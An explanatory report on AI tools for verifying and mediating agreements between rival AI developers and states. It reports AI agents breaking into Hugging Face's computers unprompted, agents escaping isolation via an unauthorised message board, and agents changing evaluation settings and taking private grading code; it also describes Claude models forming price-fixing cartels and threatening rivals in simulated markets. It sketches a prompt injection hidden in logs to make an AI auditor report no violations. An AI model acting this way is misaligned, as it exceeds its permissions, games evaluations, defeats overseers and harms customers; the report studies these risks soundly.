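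Inspectors could test Birch's records by rerunning parts of its training. Birch would save a copy of each model at regular intervals. An inspector would choose some of the intervals at random, repeat the training for each on a trusted computer, and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. If Birch had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would give the inspector about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

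Hidden chips are the weak point in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI, which used public sources to identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI had located facilities containing only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. As developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, the sites that inspectors need to find will get smaller.

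AI could help to search satellite images and sales records for secret data centres. It could also read far more material from monitored data centres than people can. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers requiring developers to submit all their training code so that inspectors could look for forbidden new methods. Inspectors could also enforce a limit on AI-generated training data by using software that detects AI-written text. But these checks apply only to the chips that inspectors monitor, so a company could still develop a forbidden method in a secret data centre and use it there.

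Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with fakes. In 2014, researchers at Princeton showed how to use neutrons to check that two warheads are identical without measuring the secret design of either. The method could expose a country that handed over a decoy for dismantling, but only if inspectors already had one warhead that they knew was genuine. The AI auditor has no records that it knows are genuine to compare with Birch's, so it needs evidence from cameras and power meters that Birch could not easily forge.

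### Whether the auditor is fooled or disloyal

Birch could also try to mislead the auditor with real records. It might hide an instruction in a log file that tells any AI model reading it to report no violations. A similar trick worked well in the AI negotiation competition. Birch might also run the auditor inside a simulation of its data centre. Forethought wants developers to build systems for detecting fake environments and test how often they succeed.

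A secret loyalty is harder to rule out. The fingerprint shows only that the model is the one both sides chose, so it would match even if that model already favoured Birch when they chose it. Alder and Birch might therefore each supply an auditor, and accept a clean report only if both auditors agreed. Alder's auditor would see Birch's secrets, but it could not reveal much if it could send out only a few yes-or-no answers. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* likewise recommends several independent checks, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

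*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors can rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible and that the best existing audits reached only the lowest. They have human auditors in mind, but Alder would need the highest level from an AI auditor too.

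An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how far people can trust AI systems with this kind of work. During a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leicht notes in *Locked Down* that nobody had told them to. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to learn how the test was scored.

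Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a related incident. On 19 July, five agents built on the work of others to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private code for grading it.

The incidents do not show how often an AI auditor would misbehave, because these agents were not auditors and had tools that a well-designed auditor would lack. But two auditors that Alder and Birch believed to be separate might find a way to communicate, and the fact that they reached the same conclusion would then be weak evidence that it was correct. If Birch's own AI agents had access to the company's logs, they might also alter them to protect a forbidden project, perhaps without any manager at Birch knowing. An audit would be safer if the auditor had no network connection and if separate devices recorded the evidence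 before Birch's agents could change it.

### Human auditors inside AI companies

People can also inspect secrets on a rival's behalf, and two companies expanded this kind of access in autumn 2026. Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). OpenAI described a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

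| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Company's power over reports | Can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | Can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The METR team can look further for unexpected problems, while OpenAI has let in a wider range of organisations. Both companies can still remove some information before a report becomes public.

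In Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee described an earlier, more restricted way of working. METR had to send each company a list of questions and show how each question related to the risk of an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in something other than readable language, but could not ask the company to describe its training process in detail. A friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the answers. On another project, a single evaluator had to hide his findings from his manager for three weeks.

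A confidential AI auditor limited to questions fixed in advance would have trouble following up a surprise. Human evaluators with broad access can do so, but nobody can erase what they learned. The evaluator METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company has to trust METR not to pass its secrets to the other, though either could sue in an American court if METR did. A Chinese laboratory would have less protection against an American evaluator, so it would have more reason to want an AI auditor whose memory can be erased.

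An audit can use both human auditors and AI. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive for a company to show its auditors directly. People would then choose the questions and follow up on the answers, and the AI would read only the most closely guarded records.

### Plan A: showing rivals the research

Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, proposes that rivals stop hiding most of their research. Under its Plan A, the United States and China would let each other and the public see almost everything an AI researcher can see, including training code, model designs and experimental results. Outsiders could also run the same experiments as the companies' own researchers. The models themselves and customers' data would stay secret.

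With this much openness, Birch would not need a confidential auditor to read its code, because Alder's engineers could read it themselves. Nobody would have to agree on a list of questions in advance, negotiate redactions or keep evaluators from talking to their colleagues. The METR employee also thinks the rules could be less precise. If a company obeyed the letter of a rule but not its purpose, researchers at rival companies would see this, and they have the expertise and the incentive to object.

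Plan A would still need physical verification, because a government could publish the research from its known data centres and hide the rest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author helped write parts of the plan, explains that both countries would move their chips to data centres that the other could inspect. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

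The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million hidden. Epoch AI has traced far fewer, but governments could demand sales records that Epoch AI cannot see. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with its hidden chips.

Openness might shorten that time, because a secret project could use every improvement public projects published. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement warned that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of such knowledge and to place Chinese researchers in American laboratories and vice versa. Another pointed out that both governments would then know the method and could use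 it in secret. Defenders of Plan A also say that it includes serious efforts to slow the discovery of better methods.

The choice depends partly on which danger is greater. If the main worry is hidden data centres, it is better to keep powerful methods secret and rely on auditors who reveal little. If the main worry is that a few officials and company employees will misjudge the risks, it is better to let many more people examine the research. The METR employee prefers openness but expects to settle for auditing. Plan A would require the leading AI companies to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

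## Whether governments and AI companies would use the tools

Every method of checking an agreement, from a confidential auditor to the openness of Plan A, needs the consent of the parties to the agreement. A sceptic can reply that this consent is missing. Governments that want an agreement can usually reach one with the tools they already have, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, when they limited their nuclear missiles using ordinary diplomacy and satellite photographs. If governments do not want an agreement, they can refuse a tool, use it to bargain harder, or take part without intending to agree.

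To share a tool, two rivals must also first agree on which mediator to use, who will run it and what information to give it. If the sceptic is right, the rivals who most need help are the least likely to accept it, and the tools mostly speed up deals that would have happened anyway.

Recent climate talks fit this view. The UN conference in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 was the longest in the history of the climate talks, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). The Turkish and Australian presidency proposed a pact that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, and the EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. The disputes over fossil fuels and finance were years old, and extra days of talks did not settle them. Meanwhile, around 80 countries that already agreed with each other signed up separately to a target of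 getting 35% of final energy consumption from electricity by 2035.

### A poll of people who work on the tools

Many people who work on cooperation tools seem to share the sceptic's doubt. In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, held a workshop in Seoul on AI for democracy. It ended with a poll of the 57 participants on Pol.is, a website that shows which statements a group agrees on. They agreed most widely that most current AI cooperation tools will fail once exposed to real political incentives. They disagreed most with a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off handing decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

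The participants included developers of tools for deliberation and cooperation, AI researchers (some from leading AI companies), people who work to strengthen democratic institutions, and researchers who worry about concentrated power. The developers' pessimism carries some weight because they had little reason to criticize their own products. But the group was small and self-selected, and it met to discuss democracy, not treaties. Each person voted on about 20 of the 33 statements on average, and the published account omits vote shares. The words "most", "current" and "fail" are also vague enough that someone who expected a few tools to succeed could have agreed. The poll is reasonable evidence that specialists consider political incentives a serious problem, but very weak evidence about how often the tools will fail.

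### Preparing, consulting and bargaining

Diplomats already use AI, but mostly to prepare for negotiations. In July 2025, climate negotiators from nine African countries tried an AI system at the UN's climate offices in Bonn. It asked them structured questions, pointed out perspectives they had overlooked and combined their contributions as they worked. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations*, 91% of participants said they had found insights they would otherwise have missed, and coordination time fell by 60%.

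The people who run ComplexChaos, the startup that co-led the project, wrote the article. Their figures come from feedback after the sessions, and they don't report a comparison with negotiators who worked without AI, or whether the nine countries later got better terms or reached any agreement sooner. The participants were looking for priorities they shared, so the trial did not test bargaining between countries with opposed interests. ComplexChaos's leaders think disagreement is a smaller problem for diplomacy than "misalignment", and anyone facing 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents would probably welcome help with misalignment. In Antalya, though, the main obstacle seemed to be disagreement.

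American diplomats use AI in similar ways. In *Leading Edge*, Kruchoski, a former State Department official, describes staff there using it for research, translation and meeting preparation. One officer used three AI systems to analyse reactions to a speech, summarise diplomatic cables and draft recommendations, and finished several days' work in an afternoon. At a six-hour event, ten teams each built a training tool, including some chatbots for practising negotiation. Kruchoski adds that such tools are "not for high-stakes use". An interviewee in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warned that even in routine work, an arms-control diplomat may come to believe her information is more accurate than it is.

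Kirill Dmitriev, President Putin's envoy for investment and economic cooperation with foreign countries, has described a use of AI that is closer to bargaining. According to APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026), he said one can ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it reflect Russia's position more fully. UNN's *Представитель путина заявил, что обсуждает детали мирного соглашения с Украиной* (2026) reports that he uses AI to work on details of a peace agreement with Ukraine. In these cases the AI advises one side and tries to improve that side's terms, and nothing in his account suggests that it helped the two sides find a deal.

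Mediators have used AI to consult large numbers of people. CMI (2026), a Finnish peace foundation, reports that the UN has held live online dialogues in Yemen, Libya and Sudan with up to about 1,000 participants at a time, using Remesh, a system that summarises where participants agree and disagree. CMI itself consulted 150 young Yemenis across 17 governorates through a WhatsApp chatbot. According to Toda Peace Institute's *AI Facilitated Youth Consultation in Yemen* (2026), participants could answer by voice or text whenever they liked, and AI then transcribed, translated and grouped the answers. People who could not safely have travelled to a meeting were therefore able to take part. However, the participants in these consultations did not command armies and had no power to sign a ceasefire.

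Local peacemakers also increasingly ask chatbots for advice. The Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which advises on peace processes, tested six chatbots on real cases from Mexico, Sudan and Syria. In IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026), the average score was 37 out of 100, up from 27 a year earlier, and the best was 47, just below the pass mark of 50. At that rate, some models may soon pass. But the test graded only the advice, and a peacemaker who gets good advice can still face a side that does not want peace.

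Japan's Team Mirai has taken AI further into politics than any of these projects. Members of the public describe a problem to the party's chatbot and answer its questions, and it drafts a proposal. If enough people support the draft, the party's lawmakers may submit it to the legislature. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded the party in 2025, and in February 2026 it won eleven seats in the lower house with almost 7% of the vote. Many of its bills are uncontroversial, such as offering men the HPV vaccine. The party takes no position on divisive questions, but puts them to a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus.

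Acting only where there is already a consensus is probably sensible for a small party, and its voters evidently like it. But an agreement to slow AI development is divisive, and two governments that acted only where they already agreed would not need a mediator.

### Whether unwilling parties will become willing

Drexler answers sceptics that leaders will see their interests differently as the danger grows, and that plans for cooperation should be ready when they do. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is a good precedent. Within a year, after years of unsuccessful talks, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how to check for them. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered two or three.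 Fear had made both sides more willing to agree, and a better way of checking might have led to a wider ban.

Climate change is a less encouraging precedent, because evidence of the danger has grown for decades without producing the agreement many governments want. It does its harm slowly and hurts some countries far more than others, while the Cuban missile crisis frightened both superpowers at once. Drexler's plan depends on AI frightening governments as the missile crisis did, without causing a catastrophe.

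Forethought expects more gradual adoption, with businesses using tools for facilitation, negotiation and arbitration first, because they save money, and diplomats following later. To shorten the delay, it wants developers to start early, work transparently and publish tests of how well their systems perform. Tools for confidential monitoring may need more help because they require large investments whose benefits are spread widely, so Forethought wants governments and philanthropists to fund them.

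Businesses are also at an early stage of using AI for negotiation. *CAPS News* (2026), published by the purchasing and supply research group CAPS Research, reports that 5% of organisations use generative AI to simulate negotiations, a form of preparation, and 23% plan to. Better figures for diplomacy may come in January 2027, when the AI Negotiation Forum plans to discuss its survey of how negotiators and diplomats use AI.

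A record of success in commerce would help persuade officials who doubt that the tools work well. It would be less persuasive to a foreign ministry that may have only one chance to get a treaty right.

### Whether an AI race is a trust dilemma

The sceptic assumes that governments would rather race than make a deal. Katzke and Futerman argue that governments would not want to race if they understood their situation. Their argument starts from what advocates of an American race already believe, namely that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, that states understand this, and that states care above all about survival.

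From these premises they derive three dangers:

- **War.** A state that expects to lose may strike first, as Drexler also warns. Keeping spies out makes this worse, because a rival that cannot steal the technology has more reason to destroy it.
- **Loss of control.** A system that could defeat the armies of great powers would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it.
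- **Concentrated power.** The few people who did control such a system could take over their own country.

Each state should therefore prefer mutual restraint to racing, even racing against a rival that holds back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. The state should hold back whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. With numbers like these, even poor monitoring might give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

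The other example shows why a government that fears superintelligence might still build it. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of its own system. It goes ahead anyway because it sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, and it considers that as bad as losing control. If monitoring reduced the 20% to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back. A government that feared the technology less would need better monitoring. If it put its own risk of losing control at 1%, monitoring would have to reduce the Chinese risk below 1%.

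The argument is persuasive to people who accept its premises, but governments may not accept them. Some officials doubt that superintelligence is close, and others may want to dominate as well as survive. If the payoff for winning alone were 12 instead of 2, a state would race even if its rival were certain to hold back, and the game would again be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to look quite different from civilian AI, which would make a ban easier to check and easier to accept. That was doubtful when they wrote and is more doubtful now, because the companies working towards superintelligence use much the same chips, staff and methods for the products they sell. They also concede a good deal to sceptics by saying that a lack of political will is a more important barrier than a lack of technical means. They hope leaders will find the will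 once they understand the danger.

### Competition law and resistance inside AI companies

An AI company that wanted to cooperate would first have to ask its lawyers whether the agreement was legal. If Alder and Birch accepted their mediator's proposal to halt large training runs for four months, two competitors would be agreeing to delay their next products. Competition law exists largely to prevent such agreements. In the United States, the Sherman Act allows prison sentences for the worst offences and lets injured customers sue for three times their losses.

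Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. An American engineers' association barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and said such arguments should be made to Congress. Regulators also have reason to suspect companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust.

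Using the mediator could itself create legal problems. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a software company, alleging that landlords gave it private data and that its recommendations helped them keep rents high. A system that receives two AI companies' secrets and then proposes the same delay to both would look similar. Even a public conditional offer carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of advertising inserts, for telling investors on a conference call that it would stop cutting prices if its rival did. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude.

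Companies still have several lawful options. Each can slow down alone, as Irving recommends, or admit outside evaluators, as Amodei offered to do. They can write technical safety standards together if the standards are not a cover for limiting competition. They can also jointly ask the government to impose a limit on all of them, or to approve a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against claims under competition law.

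The last two options depend on the government. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026). A president with that view might still approve a voluntary agreement, since it would not require new regulation.

The same lawyers might object to an AI delegate. To represent Alder well, it would need to know about the fault in Alder's latest model, and its notes could later become evidence in a customer's lawsuit. Sales staff with targets to meet and researchers who have waited months for their training run would also have reasons to argue against a delay. A delegate could learn a lot about Alder's internal disagreements by interviewing all of them, but someone would still have to overrule some of them.

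### Secrecy, domestic politics and a rival's software

An AI delegate negotiating for a government would need to know the worst terms that the government's leaders would accept. Leaders guard this secret closely, sometimes even from their own negotiators. In *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents*, the diplomat Pérez-Hernández calls confidentiality a serious unsolved problem and recommends that governments begin with low-stakes pilots. Pérez-Hernández also says that a typical colleague uses AI only to summarize draft resolutions.

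Governments will worry even more if a rival made the software. APN says it is unclear whether Dmitriev was using a Russian model, because he had earlier described conversations about Russia with Grok, which Musk's xAI makes. If a Russian envoy asked an American system how to improve Russia's terms, he told an American company something about what Russia wants.

States may also prefer having better tools of their own to using shared ones. Slunkin (2025), in *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, urges the State Department to help develop the world's most sophisticated AI models for negotiation, so that the United States keeps its advantage. The models would simulate how adversaries might react to American proposals, and perhaps create a "virtual twin" of a foreign negotiator to practise against. Such models might find compromises that both sides liked, but a foreign government would have little reason to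 accept a mediator from the country that had trained a model to predict its concessions.

Diplomats also have a reason to be unenthusiastic about AI tools, since Slunkin thinks AI could reduce foreign ministries to a bare minimum of staff within 15 to 20 years. Kruchoski finds that AI spreads through the State Department when officials adapt it to their own work and show colleagues. An AI mediator could not spread this way, because two governments would have to adopt it together, with formal approval from the top.

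Some agreements also depend on vagueness. In 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, without saying whether it meant all of them. Each side could defend its own reading at home. An AI system that flagged every unclear term, as Forethought's arbitration tool would, might have prevented the resolution from passing. Developers could let negotiators leave some terms unclear on purpose, but vague terms in an AI agreement would make cheating harder to define.

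Leaders who reach a deal must then defend it to their own public. Brewer argues in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest* that the United States needs expertise and modern tools, but also political space for negotiation, or even popular demand for it. A respected mediator can provide some of that space, because leaders can accept terms from a neutral party that they could not accept from an enemy.

Governments that agree to mediation may still reject the mediator's proposal. Argentina and Chile almost went to war in 1978 over three small islands, and the Pope agreed to mediate. In 1980 he proposed that Chile should have the islands. Chile accepted, but Argentina's military government did not. Argentina signed a treaty with similar terms in 1984, after an elected government had replaced the generals and won a referendum on the deal. The mediation helped keep the peace for years and gave the new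 government terms it could defend. An AI mediator would start with much less authority than the Pope had in two Catholic countries.

### Which kinds of reluctance a tool could reduce

A government or company is most likely to use a tool if it wants a deal but fears something specific. Monitoring can reduce the fear that a rival will cheat, and a confidential auditor can reduce the fear of exposing secrets. A mediator that asks both sides privately can help a leader who fears that making the first offer would look weak. Shared forecasts might persuade an official who sincerely doubts the danger, if she trusts whoever produced them.

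Other kinds of reluctance need remedies other than better tools. Only legislators, regulators or courts can make it lawful for companies to delay jointly. An executive who profits from racing would have to be given different incentives or replaced. A state that wants to dominate its rival, or to recover a particular territory, may fully understand the proposed deal and still refuse it. More capable software will not reassure a government that objects mainly to the country that made it.

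The later history of nuclear testing shows that both kinds of reluctance can occur together. By the 1990s seismologists could detect much smaller underground explosions than in 1963, and in 1996 states opened for signature a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a worldwide network of sensors to check compliance. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. Some senators still feared that a country could hide small tests, and better sensors might have won them over. Others wanted the United States to remain free to test its own weapons.

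## Whether better coordination helps the wrong groups

AI tools that help governments reach agreements could also help companies fix prices or military officers stage a coup, and these groups would readily use them. They face much the same obstacles as governments that want a treaty, because they cannot easily find partners or trust them, and no court will enforce their deal.

A mediator looks for deals that all its users prefer to no deal, and it need not consider anyone else. The deal it found for Alder and Birch, a halt to large training runs, might also make the public safer. But if both companies resented the cost of outside safety tests, it could just as easily propose that they both drop the tests. Forethought lists AI companies colluding against the rest of society among the dangers of its own proposals, along with crime rings and coups.

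### Groups that gain at others' expense

Cooperation benefits those who cooperate, but Dafoe and colleagues point out that it can harm the people they leave out. For example, criminals use cryptocurrencies and online reputation systems to trade with strangers, and bidders collude to rig auctions. Societies forbid some cooperation between students in an exam, or between firms in a market, because their competition is useful to everyone else.

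Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a product, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100 above what it costs to make. If two sellers compete until the price equals the cost, the customers gain about $5,000 in total. If the sellers instead form a cartel and charge $50 more, half the customers stop buying. The sellers make $2,500, while the customers' total gain falls by $3,750, to $1,250.

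Easier bargaining would help these sellers little, since two companies can already find each other and agree on a price. It might help the hundred customers more. Cartels tend to break down because members cheat, and checking on them leaves records that investigators can find. A confidential AI auditor could tell each member whether the others had kept to the price, then erase everything it had read.

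Coup plotters struggle most with recruitment. If a colonel needs twenty officers, and each one he asks has a 10% chance of reporting him, he has only a 12% chance of recruiting them all without being reported. A private version of Forethought's background networking could wait until twenty officers had asked for the same thing before introducing them to each other. It would work equally well for twenty officers who wanted to refuse an illegal order.

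### AI agents that keep prices high

Sellers who use AI may be able to keep prices high without any agreement. As *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts, Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level in simulated markets without being told to collude. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues found the same with language models.

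Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers prevent collusion. Most of their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise profits over a long period. The table compares the agents' prices with those that self-interested sellers would choose if they competed only once.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
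|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when one agent cared little about future profits or could not see when its rival had cut prices. A difference in ability had almost no effect on it, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The second result is a bad sign for the AI industry, which has only a few leading companies, with models of differing strength.

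How a company sets up its agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price each round and saw a full record of recent rounds, including their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards the competitive level when the competing agents all saw summaries of their own profits and, every 25 rounds, set the odds of charging various prices. A regulator who examined only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

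Reading an agent's written reasoning is not a sufficient check either, so regulators probably need to monitor prices directly. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models and found that the one whose reasoning most faithfully reflected how it made decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

Some AI agents form cartels openly. Andon Labs tests agents by having them run simulated businesses, and its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing might break American competition law but later moved towards similar schemes. It also broke 11 truces with its competitors, and a tool that enforced those truces would have made the cartels more stable.

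These markets were all simulations, and models may behave differently when the customers appear to be real. But Keppo and colleagues cite a study of real markets by Assad and colleagues, which found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only where all local competitors used them.

### Skills that also serve coercion

Many skills that help people cooperate also help them coerce. Someone who understands a rival can offer a better deal, but can also threaten what the rival fears losing. Learning to send messages that others believe helps liars as well as honest negotiators. Forethought has the same worry about charter tech, because a tool that finds a loophole in a constitution could help someone exploit it instead of closing it.

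AI is already better than experts at one skill of this kind, persuasion in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI systems and people tried to change the minds of almost 7,000 participants. On questions of British policy, AI moved opinions 6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. After the debaters had spent about eight hours studying and practising against the AI that beat them, the gap was still about 4 points. In another test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with people who had chatted about an unrelated topic, those who talked to AI gave about 21p more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers about 7p more.

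AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

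Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced negotiators, and an AI delegate may be harder to sway than a person. The more immediate danger is that a delegate could persuade its own side. In Forethought's design, Birch's delegate tells Birch's executives why better terms would be hard to get. If someone had tampered with the delegate, it could give the executives a great many plausible claims in favor of a bad deal. Executives could insist on short reports. These might remove the advantage, but they could also leave out something important.

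The executives could also wait before signing, if the negotiations were not too urgent. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A signed agreement would remain after the effect had faded, so a delay could protect them.

### Cooperation that rests on coercion

Developers cannot avoid these problems by building tools that support cooperation but not coercion, because, as Dafoe and colleagues note, punishment often sustains cooperation. People who sign a contract accept that a court may penalise them for breaking it, and an agreement to slow AI development would probably need penalties too.

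Cartels also rely on coordination. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, an AI agent asked a competitor to reverse its price cuts, warning that a price war would ruin the competitor first. Competition between groups can also teach cooperation within them, since members have more reason to work together when they face a rival group. Developers who train AI agents through such competition may find it hard to teach them to help their own side without also teaching them to coerce the other.

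### The case that wider cooperation is good on balance

Despite these dangers, Dafoe and colleagues propose the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widespread improvements in people's ability to cooperate usually make the world better off. They give three reasons for it and call for more research into when it holds.

Cooperation can harm outsiders more than it benefits those who take part, as the cartel example shows, even when the harm is only a side effect. If the customers could also organise, they could offer the sellers $3,000 to charge no more than cost. Both groups would be better off than under the cartel, but the customers would be paying $3,000 for prices they used to get through competition without paying extra. Wide access to bargaining tools therefore recovers the value the cartel wasted but doesn't remove its power. People who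 cannot take part in the bargaining, such as future generations, do not get even this protection.

**Gains in coercive skill cancel out only if both sides improve at about the same time.** Two evenly matched chess players who both take lessons remain evenly matched, whereas gains in cooperative skill benefit both sides. Suppose A and B normally split 100 a year evenly, but a tool that only A has lets it take 70. If B gets the tool a year later and they return to an even split, A has gained 20. If the first deal fixed the shares for ten years, A gains 200, even though B gets the tool after the first year.

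Anthropic's Project Deal gives some evidence that starting with a weaker model puts one side at a disadvantage. When its stronger model sold to its weaker one, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model. The people with the weaker model did not notice the difference, so they might not have known that they needed to catch up. Even equal access would leave an imbalance, because the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for.

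Dafoe and colleagues expect destructive abilities to cancel out through deterrence, and give nuclear weapons as an example. Leaders with nuclear weapons have been much less aggressive towards each other. But the only nuclear attacks were on Japan, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Deterrence also came close to failing in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a single failure could outweigh decades of restraint.

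**Larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller ones.** Cells combined into organisms, and tribes into cities and then states. Dafoe and colleagues consider it plausible that such groups succeeded because they were more effective than smaller parasitic or warring ones. But the European empires broke up after 1945, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 states to 193. Many large states also grew by conquest, so their success is weak evidence that they benefited the people they absorbed. Groups that succeeded by competing with others are also a poor guide to a worldwide agreement, which would have no outside rival.

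The hypothesis therefore looks most convincing for tools that reach everyone at about the same time and help large groups more than small ones. It is much less convincing for a secret tool that one side gets first.

### Promises, threats and the race to commit

Commitment tools are a special case because the device that makes a promise credible can make a threat credible too. Imagine a computer that will carry out A's instructions even if A changes its mind, and whose program B can read. A could use it in either of these ways:

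| | Instructions | Without the computer | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Pay B 30 for goods that cost B 20 and are worth 50 to A | B does not deliver | A gains 20, B gains 10 |
| Threat | Destroy B's warehouse, worth 50, at a cost of 10 to A, unless B pays 30 | B ignores the threat | A gains 30, B loses 30 |

The computer removes doubts that B would otherwise have reason to hold about A's promise to pay and its threat to destroy the warehouse. Without the computer, A saves 30 by not paying once it has the goods, and it gains nothing by destroying the warehouse once B has refused to pay.

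Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments, which need every party's consent, may favour cooperation. If the computer ran only programs that B had signed, B would sign the promise but not the threat. This would protect people from extortion but not from cartels, whose members would all sign.

Forethought warns that commitment tools could start a race to extort others. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, describes how both sides could lose such a race. Two AIs can each commit to demanding 60% of a resource, but each takes some time to verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100, they would split it evenly if neither committed, and a conflict would leave each with 20:

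| | B waits | B commits to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| A commits to 60 | 60, 40 | 20, 20 |

A does better by committing if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that B has already committed. B reasons the same way, so both may commit before either learns what the other has done. In one equilibrium of this game, each commits with a probability of one-third and gets 46.7 on average, which is less than each would get if neither could make commitments.

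A conditional commitment might not solve this. A could promise to drop its demand if B had made an incompatible one, but B could exploit that promise by demanding more. The Center on Long-Term Risk is studying a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, in which both sides bargain as before but arrange for any conflict to do less damage. If conflict left each side with 30 instead of 20, and they committed no more often than before, their average would rise to 47.8. But a milder conflict is also a weaker deterrent, so each side would commit more often. In the new equilibrium, each would commit half the time and the average would fall to 45. The Center recognises this problem and expects parties to accept such an arrangement only if it does not encourage higher demands.

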